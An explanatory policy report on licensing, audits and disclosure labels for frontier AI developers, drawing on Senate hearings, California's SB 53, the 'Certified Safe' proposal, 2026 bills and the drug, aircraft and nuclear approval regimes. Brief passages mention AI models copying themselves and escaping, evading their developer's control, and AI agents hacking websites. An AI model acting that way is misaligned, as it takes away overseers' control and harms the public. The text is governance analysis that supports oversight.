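# Licensing, Independent Audits and Nutrition-Label Disclosures for Frontier AI Developers

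## Three tools for regulating AI developers and where the proposals came from

Licenses, independent audits and nutrition-label disclosures are three tools that lawmakers and researchers have proposed for governing frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Licensing would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing a model. In an audit, an outsider would check what the developer claims and does. A nutrition label would give the public a short, standard set of facts about each model. All three came up at one US Senate hearing in May 2023, and later laws and bills have drawn on them in different combinations.

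All three tools address the same problem. A developer knows what data went into its model, how the model did in internal tests, and how often its safeguards fail, while buyers, regulators and the public know mainly what the company chooses to publish. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes a situation in which only a few self-interested private actors know about the risks, and legislators rely on them for expertise. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus gave the senators the example of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Outsiders did not know what it was trained on, even though the training data affects its biases and what its test scores mean.

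### What each tool asks of a developer

A licensing regime authorizes people or organizations to do what the law otherwise forbids, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues describe it in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024). Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, traces the idea through English history in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). One of his examples is a 1552 act that sought to control disorder in alehouses by requiring them to be licensed. A license of this kind keeps out everyone who lacks one and binds the holder to rules of conduct. Most proposals for AI would require the license before a company releases a model, and some would require it before training starts.

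Under an audit requirement, the developer still decides whether to release a model, but it must open its systems, records and practices to an outside auditor, who compares them with stated criteria. Audits usually recur, like the yearly audits of public companies' accounts.

A nutrition-label rule requires developers only to publish information about a model, normally when they release it. The label has fixed fields and standard measures so that readers can compare products. Developers already publish model cards, which describe a model's uses, test results and limits, but these usually follow no common format.

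Suppose a company's own tests show that its new model can give a beginner useful help with a dangerous pathogen. Under a licensing rule, the company would send a regulator that result, along with evidence that its safeguards work, and would wait for the regulator's approval before releasing the model. Under an audit rule, it could release the model, but an auditor would examine how it ran the tests, whether it left out bad results, and whether the safeguards it described exist. Under a labeling rule, it would report the score on a standard form, in the same units as its rivals, and customers, journalists and investors would draw their own conclusions.

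Registration looks like licensing but requires much less. To register, a company files facts about itself and its models with the government and may then proceed. Guha and colleagues compare this to checking a box, whereas a licensing agency must review an application and deliberate before granting a license. Official names don't reliably distinguish the two. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so a pesticide registration is in practice a license.

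People also confuse evaluations with audits. An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the senators the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A developer can run such a test alone. An auditor checks whether the developer ran the right tests, reported them honestly and acted on the results, which requires non-public information. Good test scores alone do not amount to an audit, though an auditor may rerun some evaluations as part of one.

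In practice, the three tools overlap. Guha and colleagues point out that a duty to publish scores on set benchmarks can work as an audit requirement, and that a duty to have the government review audits before release can work as a license. Even a disclosure rule can act as a partial ban if only a few companies can afford to comply. It therefore helps to check who can stop a release under a given bill, and at what point, whatever the bill's title calls the scheme.

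### The Senate hearing of May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing on May 16, 2023, about six months after the launch of ChatGPT. The official transcript is the committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, began by playing a recording of remarks that ChatGPT had written, read by software that had cloned his voice.

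Blumenthal then said Congress might require companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access. He also suggested "scorecards and nutrition labels", which could push companies to compete on safety and trustworthiness. During questioning, he asked whether independent testing laboratories should produce the labels. As a precedent, he cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, which tested face recognition products and produced a scorecard that gives buyers useful information about the products' strengths and weaknesses.

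Altman called the labels a great idea and added that independent audits should accompany the companies' own published results. Marcus also favored labels, but he cautioned that a high score may reflect memory if the test questions, or ones close to them, were in the model's training data. Such a score is weak evidence of how the model will handle something new. Readers of a label would therefore need to know what data the model was trained on before they could trust the scores.

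Licensing came from the witness table. In his opening statement Altman suggested that the government "might consider" licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took this up with a comparison to nuclear power: nobody can simply decide to build a reactor, because a commission licenses the plants. Graham wanted an agency that could issue a license and also take it away, and Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each witness for specific reforms in plain English, Altman gave the fullest version of his plan:

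- a new licensing agency for the most capable systems, with the power to withdraw a license it has granted;
- safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model must pass before release;
- audits by independent experts, who state whether a model meets those standards.

Marcus proposed a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for drugs, and an agency with the power to recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men about the need for a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest ones, and to build on existing regulators. When Graham pressed her on whether these tools should need a license, she said only that some of them potentially should.

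Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii told Altman she could not picture a licensing scheme that would cover so vast a technology. Altman replied that he wanted licenses because of the approach of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of thinking, and not because of what the models of 2023 could do. The best-known call for licensing was therefore a proposal about future systems from the beginning, and much of the later argument is over when those systems will arrive and how a regulator would recognize them.

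Four months later Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who was the subcommittee's ranking member, combined the ideas in a one-page "Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act". It would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations, such as face recognition. To get a license, developers would need programs for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would keep a public database of models and significant failures. Developers would have to give users easy-to-understand disclosures about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety.

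The framework includes all three tools, though it combines registration and licensing under one heading and does not set standards for granting a license. Duball and LaCasse report in *Dual US Senate hearings continue work toward AI regulation* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the subcommittee on September 12, 2023 that he backed the framework partly because it did not try to answer every question. Smith also wanted licensing duties to cover companies that deploy high-risk models as well as those that build them. Blumenthal hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year, but Congress did not turn the framework into law.

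### Which companies the rules would reach

Altman's phrase "a certain scale of capabilities" does not specify how to measure that scale. Guha and colleagues collected the criteria that had been proposed at the time. Some proposals would cover any model with dangerous capabilities, or any model more advanced than GPT-4. One draft bill used scores on public tests, including a score of at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Other proposals used the amount of computation that goes into training. Lawmakers adopted this last approach, called a compute threshold.

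The usual figure is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions and multiplications. The count is useful because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. But it is only a rough stand-in for capability, and critics object that better methods keep letting smaller models catch up with larger ones.

One version of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, combined the operation count with a cost test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, from 2027 a model would have been covered only if its training cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing, and a state office would have set the number of operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. On September 29, 2025, he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate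 Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the country. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents, but it does not require a license. Illinois has since added a requirement for outside audits, and a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would combine audits with disclosure.

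California's SB 53 sorts companies in two steps. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original run, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties. A small company with a very large model therefore still has basic duties, whereas a test based on company size alone can miss a company just when it launches something important. A bill that Graham and Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced in July 2023 would have licensed only platforms with large numbers of users and large sales. Guha and colleagues observe that OpenAI was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

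The other boundary is the kind of harm. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

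This definition is far narrower than the senators' concerns in 2023. They spent much of the hearing on election disinformation, lost jobs, songwriters' rights and local news, and Blumenthal first pictured the nutrition label as a guide to whether people could trust a chatbot's answers. None of these concerns falls under the definition. A fraud that takes a little from each of a million people in separate incidents doesn't meet it either, however large the total. A tool built on the statutory definition would measure quite different things from one built to inform ordinary users, even if both were called transparency.

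### Two tests for any proposal

Guha and colleagues propose judging all of these schemes before they are enacted, first asking whether compliance would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost. Their example is a study in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour asking chatbots about causing a pandemic and received names of pathogens and advice on obtaining them. Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers, and suggested that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good than control of chatbots. The comparison is dated because it concerned the models of 2023 and today's are far more capable, but the question still applies to any license, audit or label.

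The next two tests concern whether compliance is possible at all. One is technical feasibility, which means that engineers have agreed methods for doing what the rule demands. A proposal can fail this test because the method does not exist. Experts dispute, for example, whether anyone can reliably watermark AI-written text. A proposal can also fail because a word in the rule, such as "fairness", has several conflicting technical meanings. Or the method may exist but interfere with another goal, as when protecting people's personal data makes it harder to check whether a system discriminates against them. For frontier models, the hardest problem is measuring risk. When Guha and colleagues wrote, researchers had no agreed standard for quantifying catastrophic risk, and a licensing agency, an auditor and the designer of a label would all need one.

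Institutional feasibility means whether a government has the staff, expertise and authority to carry out the rule. The federal government has struggled with much simpler tasks. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish lists of their own uses of AI, and at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left its face-scanning system off the list. Sponsors of clinical trials must post their results in a federal database, but a study found almost 55 percent of sampled trials in violation. The law allows penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing them.

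These are failures of filing and follow-up, and licensing requires much more from the state, which must set criteria, employ reviewers, monitor developers, and be willing to revoke licenses. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer measures that help the government learn about risks without a large increase in its capacity. They recommend outside audits under public oversight and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and they advise Congress against creating a single new AI agency of the kind Altman and Graham had agreed on.

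## How an AI license would be granted, conditioned and withdrawn

Congress has never enacted a license for frontier models, so any description of the licensing process has to rely on proposals. The most complete is *Certified Safe* (2024), which follows one model from the first plans through public use and is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves new aircraft designs. At each stage, the developer must wait for a hypothetical regulator, a Federal AI Administration within the Department of Energy, to approve a document or an action.

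Approval regulation reverses the usual burden of proof. Most companies may sell a product until someone shows that it breaks a rule or does harm, but a company that needs approval must first show that its product is safe enough. If the tests are inconclusive, it may not sell the product. This matters a lot for frontier models because the science of testing them is young and often leaves room for doubt.

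### Permission to train or permission to release

A government could require a license at either of two points, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case for each. Under a deployment license, a developer may train any model but needs permission to release one widely. It gets and keeps the license by showing that it meets set safety standards. Drug makers work under a similar rule. Licensing at deployment gives the regulator a finished model to test and keeps officials out of the company's research.

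A development license applies before training starts, and the main argument for it is the risk of theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model without paying to train it. A thief could copy it from the company's servers before release, when the company has not yet had to show anyone that its security is adequate.

Companies also use models before release, showing early versions to paid testers and giving them to their own staff. They may keep some models in-house permanently to develop inventions that they then sell. A model could therefore have large effects without ever needing a deployment license. Anderljung and colleagues add that the regulator would learn from early oversight what is coming, so it could update its rules sooner.

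The conditions of a development license would mostly concern how the company works. It might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents, and assess the risks before each new training run. Governments already regulate some dangerous research this way. In the United States, most people who hold certain pathogens and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, go through security checks and accept inspections.

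The drawback is that officials would supervise research, most of which harms nobody. Anderljung and colleagues ask governments to keep that burden small, especially for new companies. They would reserve licensing of either kind for activities that could do large-scale harm and that milder rules cannot control, and they warn that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) adds an earlier stage, in which the data center is licensed. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the computers on which OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would then apply for one license to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single license at release and refuse it to any company that had trained its model carelessly. The regulator would not have to make a separate decision before training, but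 it could punish poor security only after a thief had had months to exploit it.

A license must also apply to a company, a model or a use. A company license resembles a bank's in that officials examine the firm's management, security and procedures, and the firm may then build models under it. This is fairly cheap to run because there are few firms to review, but a careful company can still produce a dangerous model. A model license requires evidence about each model. A use license would permit a specific application, such as medical diagnosis or face recognition, and would suit harms that depend on the setting. It would do little to stop a criminal who misuses a general chatbot without applying for a license.

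Most detailed proposals base licensing on more than one thing, such as the company, the model or its use. *Certified Safe* would license a model only for named settings and would certify data centers separately. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 would have licensed companies, including some whose models serve high-risk uses.

### From first notice to the end of training

In *Certified Safe*, a plan to train a model above the usual threshold of 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning, triggers the licensing process. The developer talks informally with the regulator while designing the model, then reports how much computation it plans to use. If that amount is below the threshold, the developer normally doesn't need to do anything more. The regulator may still bring a model just under the threshold, or a smaller one with an unusual design, into the licensing process.

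At this first stage, the regulator relies on the figure the developer reports. Officials who suspect it is false have to find the evidence themselves, for instance by auditing data centers. *Certified Safe* rates this as one of the easier problems, because only a few data centers can handle such a run and the spending is hard to hide.

A developer above the threshold must then apply for permission to train. The application has five parts:

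- the model's design, training data and planned uses, with trade secrets marked;
- a training schedule with the number of operations;
- forecasts of the model's test scores at several points during training, each with a margin of error;
- safety measures strong enough for a model somewhat more capable than the forecast;
- the security of every place, physical or digital, where the developer will keep the model.

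The forecasts get the closest scrutiny. Developers can make them using scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs that predict how a model's errors fall as computation and data increase. Predicting a model's score on a particular test is harder, and some abilities appear suddenly. The scheme gives developers a reason to forecast honestly, because forecasting too high means paying for security they don't need, and forecasting too low risks interrupting an expensive training run.

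A board of officials and independent machine-learning experts reviews the application. The developer bears the burden of proof, so the board will probably reject the application if it cannot verify that the forecasts are reasonable. The board can inspect a data center's locks and access controls, but the model does not exist yet, so the board can only judge whether forecasts about it are plausible. The review therefore protects better against theft than against dangerous abilities.

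Once training begins, the developer saves copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and tests them. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later forecasts, and the board can demand tighter security. The board can also halt the run. *Certified Safe* gives the example of a model that, a third of the way through training, already matches the best in the world and is still improving quickly.

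The developer may be unable to explain why a model did better than expected, because nobody understands these systems well enough. The developer still has the burden of proof in that case, but the regulator can accept weaker proof, such as new forecasts that turn out to be right or an argument that the surprising ability is harmless.

### Setting the standard and testing against it

While the model trains, the regulator leads the drafting of the certification basis, a list of requirements for release. The developer leads the drafting of a test plan, with at least one test for each requirement. Training takes months, so this planning need not delay the release much.

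*Certified Safe* calls for each requirement to be specific, with a test that reliably separates models that meet it from models that don't. It also calls for the whole list to be complete, so that a model that meets every requirement is safe enough to release. These aims conflict. A list of exact scores is easy to check but may miss a danger nobody has thought of, while a requirement such as "must not help anyone cause mass casualties" covers more but is much harder to test.

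*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting with broad principles under close supervision and adding exact rules as regulators learn more, because the risks are changing quickly and developers know more than officials about how to reduce them. Exact rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Broad principles have a further drawback in a licensing regime, because a developer that must prove its model "safe and secure" cannot know in advance how much proof is enough, which leaves the regulator with a great deal of discretion.

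After training, the developer runs the planned tests. The developer should look for the model's worst behavior, using any method that will be available to its users. For example, if customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers should fine-tune it too.

For some requirements, a developer would need to provide an argument as well as a test score. *Certified Safe* suggests laying out the argument as a tree, as engineers do in other safety-critical industries. A developer might claim at the top that its model will not help a beginner make a biological weapon. Below that, it could argue that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that its safeguards block the rest, and that staff will spot users who get around the safeguards. Test results would have to support each branch, and a regulator could see which one was weak.

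The regulator also does its own testing. It gets full access to the model, including the weights. It watches some of the developer's experiments and repeats a sample of them. *Certified Safe* advises officials not to reveal which ones they will repeat, so that the developer cannot take extra care over those. Over time the regulator would build up a private set of tests. The burden of proof is on the developer, which has to satisfy the regulator on every requirement.

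If the model falls short on a requirement, the board can ask for more evidence. If the board concludes that the model cannot pass as it stands, the developer can either retrain it or ask for a narrower release to which that requirement does not apply. A developer that retrains the model must repeat a large share of the earlier tests, because a change that fixes one behavior may alter others. Many developers would probably prefer the narrower release, since it avoids retraining. Once the model has met every applicable requirement, the board still considers the evidence as a whole before deciding whether to grant the license.

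### Conditions, monitoring and revocation

The approval comes with a model deployment card, which states where and how the company may use the model and makes any other deployment illegal. The card can also require emergency shutdown procedures, human oversight, outside monitoring, or security at the sites that run the model. Smith suggests similar conditions, including a duty to monitor users' prompts and the model's answers for signs of danger.

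A second document sets out duties that last as long as the model is in use. The developer and the regulator retest the model periodically, because people find new ways to make old models more capable. The developer reports harmful incidents and near misses, and tells the regulator when it plans to fine-tune the model to fix a problem. The model can stay in service meanwhile, though the regulator may want some tests rerun. Inspectors visit the company and its data centers.

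If violations are found, the regulator can fine the company, or suspend or revoke its certificate. Who bears the burden of proof is less clear after release than before it. *Certified Safe* does not require regular renewal, so permission continues until the regulator finds a reason to end it. Anderljung and colleagues describe a license that the developer keeps only while it demonstrates compliance, so a company that stopped producing evidence could lose its license even if nobody had shown that the model did harm.

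Revoking a license works best when the model runs on the company's own computers, because the company can switch it off. Revocation works poorly once a developer has published the weights, as Meta has with its Llama models. Smith notes that anyone can download or modify those models. Withdrawing the license would not bring back the copies, so the licensing decision made before an open release is close to final.

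Inspectors also have to know which model they are looking at. A developer could get approval for one model and quietly offer another, or let its own staff use an uncertified one. *Certified Safe* lists this among the problems that need much more work before licensing could succeed.

### An example: a run of 3 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a developer plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. The dates, scores and other details below are illustrative. The company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent of that capacity in practice. Its cluster therefore performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and the run takes 7.5 million seconds, or about 87 days.

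| When (illustrative) | What the developer files | What the regulator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | Report of planned computation | Whether the project needs a license |
| Month 1 | Application to train, with forecasts and security plans | Whether to authorize training, by month 3 |
| Months 3 to 6 | Checkpoint scores and a draft test plan | Whether to let the run continue, demand more security or halt it |
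| Month 6 | The finished model, with the agreed requirements and test plan | Whether final testing can begin |
| Months 6 to 8 | Test results and safety arguments | Whether to certify the model, ask for more evidence or refuse |
| After release | Incident reports and new test results | Whether to fine the company, or suspend or revoke the certificate |

The first problem arises on day 29, when the run has used 10^26 operations. The model scores 55 percent on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, above the 30 to 40 percent forecast in the application. The board lets training continue after the company files new forecasts and reduces the number of employees with access to the weights. The next checkpoint's score falls within the new forecast range.

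One requirement for public release is that expert testers trying to get the model's help with a dangerous pathogen succeed in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts. Suppose the company's testers make 1,000 attempts and all of them fail. This doesn't show that the model meets the requirement, because a model with a true success rate of 3 in 1,000 would give the same result about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, the company needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. It has to run the other 2,000 because it bears the burden of proof. If the government had to prove the model unsafe, the first 1,000 attempts would have provided no evidence for its case.

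None of the company's 3,000 attempts succeeds. The regulator then makes 3,000 attempts of its own, using methods the company has not seen, and 12 succeed. That is 4 in 1,000, so the model fails.

The company can argue that the 12 answers contained nothing useful, and the board may ask for an experiment to support this. It can retrain the model to strengthen its safeguards and then repeat much of the testing, which delays the decision by two months. Or it can ask to offer the model only to a few vetted business customers, under a certificate with a different biology requirement. If none of this satisfies the board, the company may not release the model. Its employees may not use the model either, because *Certified Safe* treats internal use as a form of deployment that needs approval.

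### Bills that ask for less than a license

The bills before Congress in 2026 focus on early access and testing. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would give an AI Safety Board access to models 45 days before release. Early access gives officials time to test a model and warn about it, but does not by itself let them block its release.

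On September 29, 2026, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz of Texas objected and that Warner said two days later he would keep trying. Warner expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 elections. On the day of the objection, House Speaker Mike Johnson was at the White House with AI executives, where Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he promised "steady hands" but no legislation.

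Warner's other bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act of July 2026, shows the difference between access and approval more clearly. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release. Those that did not would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. But release would not depend on the agency finishing its tests, as the law firm King & Spalding notes in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*. A developer that handed over its model on time could release it on day 22 even if testing was incomplete.

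That bill also has a different trigger. The text from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) covers any model that performs well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks posing serious risks to national security, the economy or public health. This test could catch a small but dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss, but it would work poorly for a license to train, because a company cannot test a model before building it.

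Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the 2023 framework, also have a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Energy Department would have 90 days after enactment to set up a program to test the most advanced systems for dangerous behavior, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that did not comply. The program's stated purpose is to assess risks and inform federal oversight. On that description, companies would have to submit their models for testing, but the program would not rule on each release. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in remarks quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

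The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on September 29, 2025. A year later the bill was still waiting for a vote, and Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders to hold one. Their letter cited recent cases of AI agents hacking into public websites. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

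A draft under negotiation in the Senate comes closer to a license. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an account of reporting by Reuters, the draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Officials could therefore refuse a release, but it would apparently go ahead unless they acted, so the government would have to make the case against a model. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

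They were also arguing over who should run the safety tests, and earlier proposals differ on this. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. Warner's July bill divides the work between the National Security Agency and a new board at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. A bill from the previous Congress, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would also have given the work to Commerce. Smith sees a case for either department. Commerce has experience with export controls and AI testing, while Energy has the national laboratories, with their supercomputers, and already guards nuclear secrets. Whichever office ran the tests would need expert staff and enough computing power for experiments, and Smith thinks how quickly it could act may matter most.

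## What drug, aircraft and nuclear approval suggest about licensing AI

Most designs for an AI license copy an industry in which the government already approves products before anyone may sell or use them. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus cited drugs and Graham cited nuclear power, while *Certified Safe* follows the approval of aircraft. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton also wants an approval system like the FDA's for drugs. In all three industries, regulators can refuse an application because certain test results count as failure, and applicants know in advance roughly what those results are. An AI regulator would need similar criteria for refusing a license.

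### Drugs

US law bans the sale of a new drug until the FDA approves it. Congress first required companies to submit evidence of safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* recounts, the manufacturer had checked the medicine's flavor, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required proof that a drug works.

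Before testing a drug on people, a company sends the FDA its animal studies and a plan for the trial. The agency has 30 days to review them, and it can impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or stops the trial. Testing starts with small groups, so that a dangerous drug harms few people before anyone notices. The FDA's *Step 3* gives the usual figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
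|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and look for signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find rarer side effects | 25 to 30% |

At these rates, only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter trials get through all three phases. The trials and the gaps between them typically take six or seven years, and the FDA then has six to ten months to decide.

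*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) puts the average cost of developing one drug at $173 million. Including the cost of failed drugs raises the average to $516 million, and adding the cost of tying up investors' money for years raises it to $879 million. Failure and waiting therefore account for about 80 percent of the total. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) gives a median of $708 million and a mean of $1.31 billion. The mean is higher because a few drugs are very expensive. Waiting would hurt AI developers even more than drug companies, since a newer model usually overtakes theirs within a year.

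Every trial also needs a measure of success, called an endpoint, such as deaths, strokes or the ability to walk. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2017), a draft that the agency finalized in 2022, recommends that companies choose the primary endpoint, the one used to judge whether the drug works, before the trial begins. Otherwise they could measure many things and report whichever came out well. If a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes for a useless drug, and each has a 5 percent chance of looking like a success by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will.

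A drug company and the FDA can agree in writing on the design of a trial. Once testing begins, the agency can change that agreement only if the company consents or a substantial scientific problem emerges. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe, fail to show that it is safe, or leave too little information to judge.

Drug law gives officials wide discretion over how much evidence is enough. For decades the FDA generally wanted two rigorous studies, the second to check that the first was not a fluke. In February 2026 its leaders made one study the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). About 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had already relied on a single study, and *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*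 (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number since 2017. If an AI law required "adequate testing," regulators could likewise make the standard stricter or looser without a vote in Congress.

After approval, companies run further studies, often on several thousand patients. The FDA can withdraw a drug if new evidence shows that it is unsafe, usually after a hearing, and can suspend approval immediately if the danger is imminent. But the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) finds that the agency has much less power once a drug is on sale than before. Doctors and insurers can also decline to prescribe or pay for a drug they distrust, whereas there are few such intermediaries between an AI developer and its users.

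### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of a new airliner by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer and the agency agree on the tests, which range from loading the structure on the ground to flying prototypes in harsh conditions. The manufacturer may sell the aircraft once the FAA finds that the design meets federal safety rules.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees know the design better than outsiders do, but they work for a company that wants its aircraft approved on schedule.

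The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known failure of this arrangement. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail at a time, from the 0.6 degrees in the original safety analysis to 2.5 degrees. The FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing's staff, and some of the agency's own specialists did not learn of the change. False sensor readings set off the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

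*Certified Safe* adds that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to waive a requirement for the plane and, during certification, hid what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a federal fraud charge. A 2020 law gave the FAA a say in which employees do the delegated work and set penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

An AI regulator would depend on the companies at least as much, because they employ most of the experts and have the computers needed for large tests. The 737 MAX also shows that a safety analysis can go out of date while the product is still changing. AI developers adjust their models up to the day of release and afterwards, so a regulator would have to know which version each test covered.

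There is some reason to expect AI developers to behave better than Boeing did. Drug companies earn most of their profit from new products, so they have a strong motive to stay on good terms with the agency that will review the next one. *Certified Safe* argues that AI developers have a similar motive because their models quickly fall behind, while aircraft makers have a weaker one because they rarely seek approval for a new design.

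The report also cites US airlines' safety record as a reason to copy the FAA, with two deaths between 2010 and 2024 and more than ten million flights a year. That figure leaves out the 346 people who died abroad on a plane model the FAA had certified. It also predates the January 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, though a flaw in the airliner's design did not cause it.

### Nuclear plants

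The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor in two ways. Under the older procedure, a company gets a construction permit based on a preliminary design, builds the plant, and then applies for an operating license. It can therefore spend billions of dollars on a plant and still not be allowed to run it. Since 1989, a company has also been able to apply for a combined license, which settles most questions about the design and site before construction. Before loading fuel, the company must then show that the finished plant meets a list of acceptance criteria.

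Separate licenses to train and release an AI model would resemble the older procedure for reactors. A developer could pay for an expensive training run and then be denied a license to release the model. The combined license avoids much of this risk, but it requires the regulator to know in advance what a safe finished product looks like. Engineers can specify a reactor in detail before anyone builds it, but developers have to train a model to learn what it can do.

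People disagree about whether licensing made nuclear power scarce and expensive in the United States. Critics note that costs rose steeply in the 1970s and 1980s as regulators changed safety requirements for plants already under construction, and that companies then stopped ordering reactors. Defenders of the regulator blame slow growth in electricity demand, high interest rates and poor management.

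Both critics and defenders of nuclear regulation can cite the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted their combined license in 2012. The second reactor entered service in 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost roughly $35 billion, against an early estimate of $14 billion. Most of the overrun came after the license was granted, and the main contractor went bankrupt during construction. But regulation may still have contributed, because the builders had to meet nuclear quality standards throughout. A May 2025 executive order told the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. This could shorten the wait before construction but would do little about problems during construction.

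The US practice of sorting nuclear facilities into hazard categories, each with its own required safeguards, would be easier to copy. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months. Using it would mean placing a model in the right category and checking its safeguards, without having to prove that the model is harmless. Officials would still need tests that can distinguish the categories.

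### Where drug approval fits AI poorly

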